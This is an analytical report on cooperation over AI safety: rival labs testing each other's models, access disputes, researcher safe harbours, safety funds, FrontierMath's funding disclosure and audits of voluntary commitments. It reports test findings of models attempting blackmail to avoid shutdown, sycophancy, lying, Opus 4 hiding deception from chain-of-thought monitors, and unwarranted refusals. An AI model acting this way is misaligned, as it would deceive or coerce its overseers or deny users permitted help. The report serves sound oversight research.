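Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model, and o3 did better than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons or terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a staged scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

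The two reports can seem to contradict each other because they measured different kinds of refusal. In OpenAI's tests, which counted refusals to answer factual questions, the Claude models refused too often. Anthropic counted unwarranted refusals in strange simulated situations, and o3 had the highest rate, at about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

### What the companies learned, and the limits of the tests

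OpenAI got outside confirmation that o3 held up well. It also got evidence that its other models were too helpful to people with bad intentions, and that its models could be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they were wrong. OpenAI replied that it was already working on these problems and that GPT-5, released that August, had improved on them. Neither company tested GPT-5 in the pilot, so the results don't show whether it had improved. OpenAI also said it valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional behaviour, such as whistleblowing, which went beyond its internal priorities.

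Anthropic found that its larger model, Opus 4, did worse than a competitor's model on most of Anthropic's own measures. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the models that most often endorsed a simulated user's delusions after initially resisting them. In OpenAI's tests, simulated students tried to talk a model acting as a maths tutor into giving away the answer. Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off resisted much better than Opus 4 with its reasoning on.

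Each company published results that favoured its rival, which is a good sign of honesty. However, each had chosen its own tests, and both admitted that their artificial scenarios were a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between the companies' models, partly because it had developed many of its tests by attacking its own models. This can distort results considerably. Suppose two equally robust models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated. If one developer keeps only the 100 questions that its own model failed, its model will fail all of them and the rival's will fail about 10. OpenAI's selection was much less extreme, but the Claude models' lead over o3 when instructions conflicted may be partly due to it.

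Anthropic's tests had different weaknesses. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which could have introduced bias. Most of its tests also used software that did not follow best practice for OpenAI's API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Even with better software, each company would still have had the advantage of knowing its own models better, but the two could have reduced this problem by checking each other's set-up before the tests began.

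### A commercial dispute in the same summer

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to benchmark progress and improve safety was standard in the industry.

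Testing a competitor's model for safety is hard to separate from testing it to improve one's own product. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had compared its own models with Claude on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Comparing how two models answer someone in distress is a safety test, but the results can also help a company improve its product.

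Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return. If the pilot had started a few weeks later, OpenAI's testers might have had to negotiate for access during a public quarrel.

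That June, Anthropic had already withdrawn most Claude access from Windsurf, a smaller developer that makes a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity and also said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI did not end up buying Windsurf.

A separate agreement for safety testing could prevent some of this trouble. Anthropic's terms already made an exception for uses it had expressly approved, so it could approve a list of safety tests in writing. The testers should have their own accounts, which would stop other teams from using safety access for product work. The agreement should also continue if the companies have a dispute over something else. Anthropic could still suspend a tester who misused the answers, but would otherwise have to give reasonable notice before ending access. A university group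 or a small developer needs this protection even more than OpenAI does.

### A second agreement that the companies abandoned

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's models in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

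*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports, from second-hand accounts, that the two companies got as far as drafting contracts before dropping the plan for unknown reasons. Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could use the model's answers for distillation. A written warning could also increase a company's liability if it releases the model anyway, a danger Elon Musk raised while proposing a similar scheme.

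The first two are weak objections to the reported terms, since any paying customer can already question a released model and look for faults. Liability is a more serious concern. Ehsan concludes that testing between rivals almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. That is too strong, because the same two companies had done it voluntarily a year earlier. But the 2025 pilot was a single exercise, and a standing contract would have produced such warnings regularly.

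The safety work that OpenAI began with Anthropic and Google DeepMind later in 2026 does not seem to include testing each other's models. IT之家's Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) mentions no such tests, and reports OpenAI's view that the companies needed no antitrust exemption to coordinate.

Neither the pilot nor the abandoned agreement included a smaller developer. Companies can test each other's released models without announcing it, as OpenAI did before the API dispute, so published exchanges are a poor guide to how much testing happens.

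### Testing through a neutral party

A neutral tester can get earlier access than a rival. NIST reported that the US and UK government safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and shared their findings with the company. By contrast, the 2025 pilot and the 2026 proposal covered only released models. A government institute has no competing product, so a developer's trade secrets are safer there than with another AI company.

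Using a neutral tester also reduces the number of agreements needed when many companies take part. If n companies all test each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, but with a shared tester they need only n. Six companies would need 6 agreements instead of 15, and thirty would need 30 instead of 435. A neutral body can also give every model the same test, which makes the results easier to compare. For two companies that already have the staff and tests, however, a direct exchange may be quicker and cheaper than setting up a new body.

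It is less clear whether rivals or neutral testers produce more candid results. A rival's engineers know from experience where such models tend to fail and have a commercial reason to look hard. But they may go easy on a company that is about to publish a report on their own model. A neutral tester avoids that temptation, though it may soften its findings to keep its access or funding.

Neutral testers also depend on the companies' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the UK institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Yet both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators at about the same time, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), which also described doubts about the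 evaluators' independence and the state of the science. A company that can choose among several testers may drop the one it finds most troublesome.

Smaller developers have more to gain from a neutral tester. A frontier company would learn little by testing a small firm's model, and the small firm probably could not spare the staff to test a frontier model properly, though it can use a public benchmark such as AILuminate. Compulsory tests, however, have fixed costs that weigh more heavily on small firms, as Ehsan points out. In July 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to extend the White House's planned reviews to models from competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Safety is a fair argument for that, but the two companies also had a commercial interest in making their rivals go through the same process.

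An outsider can also review a company's reasoning instead of testing its model from scratch. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report together with an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a review takes less work than a full set of tests, but the reviewer has to rely more on what the company supplies.

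### Lighter forms of joint work

Companies can share their test methods without giving a rival special access. Anthropic released materials from the pilot, and its *Alignment Science Blog* also lists Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. A small developer can run such a tool on its own model without a competitor's permission, though it still needs computing time and someone who can interpret the results. Shared tools would also help with larger exchanges. OpenAI said after the pilot that more standardisation would make future rounds easier.

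Joint research papers require even less of the participants. In July 2025 researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, reading this text is a fragile but effective way to detect possible scheming.

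The pilot gave an early sign that the method might be fragile. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this quite openly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it went on to deceive, so someone reading its reasoning would have found the deception harder to spot.

A researcher who signs a paper endorses its conclusions, but the signature alone does not oblige their employer to do anything, so signing papers together is a fairly easy way for competitors and academics to cooperate. A coordination body could ask each company to commit more firmly by reporting, for every new model, how often the chain of thought revealed misbehaviour that testers had found by other means.

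## Working with academic and independent researchers

An academic group can easily sign a joint paper, but to run its own study of a frontier model it needs access to the model, funding and the freedom to publish the result, and one company may control all three. Independent researchers, such as non-profit groups and freelance testers, are in the same position, often without a university's lawyers.

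Companies have good reasons to make the relationship work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that outside testers are far more numerous and varied than any company's own staff and have no commercial tie to the developer. Outside testers have also found flaws that companies missed, for example by asking a model forbidden questions in languages its training data barely covered.

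### What each level of access permits

Researchers can study a model from several distances, and the distance limits what they can conclude.

| Access | What researchers can study | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | How the product treats ordinary users | Whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it |
| API | How often a failure occurs over thousands of automated tests | Whether the company changed the model between tests |
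| API with extra detail, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Why training produced that behaviour |
| Downloadable weights | The model's internal workings, and the effect of removing its safeguards | Whether the findings apply to closed models |
| Company records, such as usage data or training data | What people really do with the model, or where a behaviour came from | Whatever the company removed before sharing |

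Access to a model version that does not change is one of researchers' main needs. Suppose a doctoral student finds in March that a model gives dangerous medical advice in 12 per cent of tests, and a reviewer who repeats the tests in June gets 4 per cent. The company may have fixed the fault, or the student may have made a mistake. If the company kept dated versions available for a year, the reviewer could repeat the tests on the March version to find out which.

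Convenience also affects which models get studied. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that most outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to access, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. Companies that made testing harder therefore got less scrutiny, whether or not their models were safer.

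### A trial with a company's own usage data

Outsiders rarely see records of how people use chatbots. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

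The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software grouped similar answers and dropped groups too small to protect people's privacy. The researchers received a description and a count for each remaining group but never saw the conversations. The Stanford group found that over half the conversations involved people handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

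The contract limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the researchers had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first write-up, and that Anthropic asked them to make some corrections to their description of its method.

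These are good terms, but Anthropic's own team still made the final decision on what data to share. It altered or withheld between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, mainly those that described how users got around safeguards. That share is small, but a researcher who studies jailbreaks would want exactly that part. Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. It may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could read the conversations to check.

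For its pilot, Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted to cope with early problems, which is sensible for a first attempt. But Longpre and colleagues warned that access often depends on connections, and that researchers without them may never hear back from a company. Anthropic has invited other researchers to express interest, though it found the pilot slow and expensive to run. An outside panel could choose among the applicants so that the company doesn't select its own examiners, though this would not make the work cheaper.

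### Why researchers feared bans and lawsuits

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour usually means asking it for things that the company's terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. When a laboratory's account is suspended, its other projects that depend on the account also stop.

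Lawsuits were less common but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act permits lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections, which fairly describes many jailbreaks. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

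According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded by choosing milder subjects, delaying their work or sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem was. They acknowledge that their sample excludes anyone already deterred by fear of liability. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but this offers little reassurance to a student who cannot predict when the rules will be enforced.

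### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour protects people who act in good faith from penalties. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and to say publicly that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers an open appeals process, and reinstates anyone it has suspended by mistake.

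In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it and might have to justify their actions in court. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which take months, but less well for account bans, because an automated monitor has to distinguish a chemist from a poisoner within minutes when a user asks forty questions about nerve gas.

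They therefore suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance. Each would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. A large university could probably manage this, but a small college might not want the liability, and a freelance tester belongs to neither. Freelancers and researchers at small colleges would then have to rely on the appeals process, which helps only after the company has closed their accounts. A company that wants to hear from all of these researchers needs both advance approval and an appeals process.

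Who judges good faith matters even more. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but kept the final decision on good faith for themselves. A researcher with embarrassing findings could not rely much on such a promise, because it would protect them only as long as the company wanted it to. Longpre and colleagues made independence from the company's "sole discretion" the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test, so governments would have to provide protection from prosecution.

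### Getting a report to everyone it concerns

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need somewhere to report the flaws they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a wider group that included software security experts, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each company that legally protects those who report, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects.

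Sharing reports of flaws matters because a jailbreak for one language model often works on others, as Bommasani and colleagues note. A flaw can also concern companies that did not build the model. If an image generator readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should check that data for real abuse images, and developers who built apps on the generator should check their apps for the same fault.

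Without shared infrastructure, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on eight models may have to send eight separate reports, some to addresses that nobody monitors. With a standard form, they would write a single report, which could record the models and versions tested, the number of attempts and successes, the possible harm and the planned publication date. A coordination body could confirm the result and forward the report. The Frontier Model Forum already has a channel between its members that could carry such reports, but a small developer outside the Forum would need another way to get them.

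### What companies had adopted by 2026

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour proposal in March 2024. OpenAI read a draft and widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat ambiguous.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from any of its terms that would restrict the work, and agrees not to sue. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers tests for unintended outcomes as well as security holes, so it is broader than most of the safe harbours of 2024. It excludes people who withhold findings until someone pays them, and those who copy a system to build a competing product.

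The statement covers only research on the company's own systems that people report to the company while the programme is active. It neither promises to restore a suspended account nor names an independent judge of good faith. Researchers who are unsure should ask the company first, which may be awkward if they are investigating that company.

Frontier companies have mostly kept their own arrangements. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and assigns their work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish in its disclosure policy but asks to coordinate the timing. It also runs bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws, now including flaws in its models. These programmes are private, so researchers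 outside them have to use an email address for safety reports.

Appeals processes are easier to find than they were. Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of one at Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic now publishes figures on appeals. Between July and December 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700, or 3 per cent. These figures cover all users, so they don't show how researchers fared. A separate count for researchers would show whether the process works for them.

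### A fund that company money started

Access is of little use to a group that cannot pay its staff. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that began in late 2023, was an early attempt by frontier companies to help with funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

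The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The average grant was therefore about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. Before running costs, at most about $2.8 million remained after both rounds, and the Forum has reserved it for narrow projects on urgent problems.

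One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with a grant from the fund. Its 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot practical work with viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Rivals would have had less reason to trust a test written by a single company, and few companies employ enough virologists to write good questions.

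Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities among the 11 second-round recipients; the rest are non-profit groups and private companies. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which built a similar test for bacteria in earlier work for the fund, received money again. Funding a team again after it has delivered is reasonable, but a fund that is supposed to widen the field should also track how much of its money goes to previous recipients.

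The fund's manager changed between the rounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over. Applicants who had responded to calls from late 2024 did not get a decision until November 2025, and the change may have lengthened their wait. A university group could easily lose a good postdoctoral researcher in that time.

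The move also brought the fund closer to its donors. The Forum now pays the grantees, and the board that oversees it includes employees of companies whose models the grantees test. The Forum said it chose the second-round projects from more than 100 proposals through a rigorous review, but it did not name the reviewers. There is no sign that anyone steered a grant, but the Forum could remove much of the doubt by letting an outside panel choose the recipients and by publishing the panel members' names and financial interests.

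### A fund that a government runs

The Alignment Project is larger and has more kinds of donor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
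|---|---|---|
| Total money | $12 million | £27 million |
| AI company donors | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other donors | Three foundations and one investor | Public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia, philanthropies and investment funds |
| Manager | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
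| Grants | 23 in two rounds | 60 in one round |
| Success rate | About 1 in 10 (second round) | About 1 in 13 |

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. The winning projects include work in economics, mathematics and cognitive science that has no obvious place in a company's product plans.

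OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money but could not easily have used it to choose the winners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant funded more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. Other donors could do the same. A company that gives money after reviewers have ranked the proposals can still influence how many projects go ahead, but has much less say over which ones.

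Government management does not remove every conflict of interest. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. In a small field, anyone qualified to advise is likely to know some of the applicants, and the advisers may have played no part in choosing the grants. But neither the institute's announcement nor the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* explains how the project handled possible conflicts.

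The Alignment Project did not promise every grantee the right to publish. When applicants asked whether they would need approval, the UK AI Security Institute answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and who was funding it. An applicant could therefore spend weeks on a proposal before learning whether a doctoral student could use the results in a thesis.

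The money may not last, either. In February 2026 the government expected a second round to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later stated that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. A laboratory cannot build a team around a fund that may not return, and its best people may leave for one of the companies that helped pay for the fund.

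### Does company money change the research?

There is little direct evidence about AI safety grants. A convincing test would be to give the same question to several teams, some funded by companies and some not, and compare their answers. A fund with 60 projects could afford to try this on a small scale.

The indirect evidence suggests that company money affects which questions researchers ask. The AI Safety Fund's second round invited work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and the Forum itself works on the first two. These subjects are important, and a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus could easily embarrass a donor. But a fund that companies pay for and manage is unlikely to support research on whether they should build such models at all. The researchers who chose milder subjects for fear of losing their accounts were also responding to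 their dependence on companies, though for access rather than money.

Company money can also influence who learns what, and when. Bommasani and colleagues describe how energy companies did not fully tell policymakers what they had learned about their products' effects on the climate. The companies did that research themselves, so the example supports independent studies more than it counts against company grants. But it also shows why a grant should not give the donor control over publication.

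Researchers who take company money often defend it by saying that nobody else offered enough. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, approached several potential funders about funding a difficult mathematics test before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. This defence was reasonable in 2024 but has since become weaker, at least for well-known organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a gift of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, nearly twice as much as the entire AI Safety Fund. A new university group with no track record can't expect a similar gift and may still have to choose between company money and no funding.

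### What the FrontierMath contributors were not told

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard mathematics problems, to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, the leading models could solve less than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent (Fortune, 2025). The public learned the same day that OpenAI had supported the test.

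In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the FrontierMath problems alleged in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email. Most apparently believed that Epoch AI would keep the questions and answers private, but OpenAI had access to most of both.

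Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians, though not consistently, that an AI laboratory was paying, but had not named the laboratory. Besiroglu wrote that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account, in which the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract let Epoch AI say that a company was paying but not which one. In that case, Epoch AI chose to withhold much of what it did not tell the mathematicians.

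It turned out that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

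Even if OpenAI kept that promise, access gave it an advantage. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. Suppose it has 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 30 per cent, and runs them all on 250 problems. Luck will typically move each score up or down by about 3 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 35 per cent. The published score is then about 5 points too high, even though nobody has trained on the answers or lied.

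The 50 problems with hidden solutions are a good defence against outright cheating, because a model that had memorised the other 250 answers would do far worse on them. A small exaggeration would be much harder to detect. A model that can really solve 30 per cent would get about 15 of the 50 right, but anything from 9 to 21 would be unsurprising, so one run could not reveal a 5-point exaggeration. The 30 per cent and 5-point figures are invented and do not suggest that OpenAI's score was inflated, but the example shows why outsiders needed to know who had access to the benchmark before they could interpret that score.

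The contributors had a separate grievance because they did not know that a frontier company could improve its models using the problems they helped write. Some would probably have declined to help if they had known, and an apology could not restore their chance to make that choice.

Epoch AI promised to let contributors to future tests see, before they took part, who was paying and who could use the data. It also promised to publish this information without being asked, and began contacting the mathematicians individually. These changes directly address what went wrong. OpenAI continued to commission harder problems from Epoch AI, so the promise soon applied in practice.

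### Unpublished work shared with a model

Academics who use a company's model in their research may have to show the model unpublished work. For example, a university team might ask a model to help interpret a gene that protects bacteria from antibiotics, and three months later the company that owns the model might announce the same discovery.

The company may have copied nothing, since two teams searching the same public databases can find the same thing independently. But the university team could not inspect the company's systems, so it would have to take the company's word, and credit for finding something first can decide who gets the next job or grant.

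A research group can partly protect itself. Some consumer users have opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models, according to the appendix to its usage study, so a group should check its members' settings before anyone pastes in a draft. It should also keep dated notes of what it shared. A company that competes with its customers in science could offer research accounts with a written promise not to train on their contents, and let an outside auditor check the access records after a dispute.

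### Terms that each side can ask for

Most of these disputes were about terms the parties could have written down at the start. A fair agreement protects the company's legitimate secrets without letting it control the findings.

| Subject | What researchers can ask for | What the company can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Review only for security, privacy and factual errors | Removal of working attack instructions and personal data |
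| Time limit | A fixed period, after which silence counts as consent | A longer period for a serious flaw that it has not yet repaired |
| Funding | The sponsor's name, and who can see the data, before anyone starts work | A statement of which decisions it did not control |
| Findings | No veto, and the final say over wording | The right to publish a reply |
| Access | Continued access until the study ends, whatever the early results | Suspension for proven misuse, with written reasons |
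| Credit and ownership | Agreed authorship, and the right to reuse methods in later work | Recognition of its data, tools and staff time |

The exception for confidential information needs the most care. Anthropic's pilot agreements included one, and most companies would insist on it. But if the contract does not define confidential information, a company could use the exception to veto any result it dislikes. The two sides can prevent this by listing what counts as confidential, such as unreleased products, customers' names and details of how a safeguard works, and by stating that a model's measured behaviour never does.

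The deadline should bind the company as well as the researcher. For example, a group sends the company its draft on 1 March. The company has until 31 March to object, and for each objection it must identify the sentence and the permitted reason. If they still disagree, a referee whom both accepted at the start decides by 15 April. The group publishes on 16 April with any corrections the referee required. If the draft describes an unrepaired jailbreak, the group may hold back the method for up to 90 days from the day it reported the flaw, but can publish the rest on time.

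A referee costs money, and a company may not want to let an outsider rule on its secrets. The company could limit the referee to deciding whether an objection fits one of the listed reasons, which does not require much knowledge of the business. If it refuses this too, the researchers should at least keep the right to say in the paper that the company made them remove something, and roughly what the removed material was about.

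A professor with one grant cannot easily negotiate with a frontier company's legal department, and a freelance tester would find it even harder. A coordination body could help by publishing a standard contract and a list of the companies that accept it. Researchers would save weeks of negotiation, and a company that wanted a veto would have to ask for it openly.

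## Checking whether participants keep their promises

A list of companies that accept a standard contract doesn't show which of them keep to it. If nobody can check, a company that keeps its promises looks just like one that breaks them, so keeping them earns it no trust.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is careful. Careful companies keep 95 per cent of their safety promises, and careless ones keep 50 per cent. If the firm sees its rival keep one promise, its confidence should rise to 74 per cent:

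0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74

In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to race, each had to be more than two-thirds sure of the other. If a firm starts out 60 per cent sure, seeing its rival keep one promise would raise its confidence above that threshold, while seeing it break one would cut its confidence to 13 per cent. Its confidence would stay at 60 per cent if it could not see what its rival did, or if the promise was so easy that a careless company would be as likely to keep it as a careful one.

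### Writing a promise that others can check

In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". A company could claim to have done this after one phone call. A checkable promise needs a named act, a date, evidence and a judge:

| Part | Possible wording | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The company will send the coordination body every jailbreak it rates as serious | Whether a general briefing counts |
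| Date | It will do so within ten working days of confirming the jailbreak, starting on 1 March | Whether "not yet" is a breach |
| Evidence | Every six months, it will publish how many it found and how many it sent | Whether outsiders must take its word |
| Judge | An outside reviewer will compare those numbers with its internal log | Whether it may mark its own work |

A company that promises to report serious jailbreaks could avoid reporting one by rating it as minor, so a reviewer should re-rate a few of the jailbreaks rated minor. Precise promises go out of date faster than vague ones, so a company needs a way to change them, preferably by announcing the change and the reason before the deadline passes.

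### How 16 companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions. It answers them for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from the vague wording of the promises. If both scorers said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be roughly 0.5, so small differences between companies mean little.

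The large differences are harder to dismiss. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies that signed early did much better than those that signed later:

| Signed | Companies | Average overall | Average for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 75% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | 25% |
| All | 16 | 53.3% | 53% |

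The September group had more than 15 months before the scoring, so lack of time is a weak explanation for its lower scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better suited the early signatories' existing business practices. Six of those seven companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum, or of being a large company with staff to write such documents. They also do not show that the Forum improved its members, because it admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines.

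The information-sharing score covers four questions. All 16 companies got a point for joining a suitable forum because they belonged to the US government's AI safety consortium. Nine had shared non-public information with other companies, seven belonged to a forum that exchanged information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had given the government non-public information. Without the easy point for joining a forum, the average falls from 53 to about 38 per cent. The evidence predates the Forum's sharing agreement of March 2025, so a new count might be higher.

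Some of the other averages need similar care. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make neither still got the points. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The study's summary gives that average as 17 per cent, but its results give 23 per cent. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because it scores 0 in one count and 100 in the other. Readers can find this discrepancy because the researchers published every score.

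A more serious drawback of relying on public evidence is that a good practice kept confidential scored the same as no practice at all. With one exception, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reason to hide how it guards its weights. A false statement on a company's website could also earn a point. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each promise, for instance six months after making it. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments beside its actions.

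### What companies' safety policies commit them to

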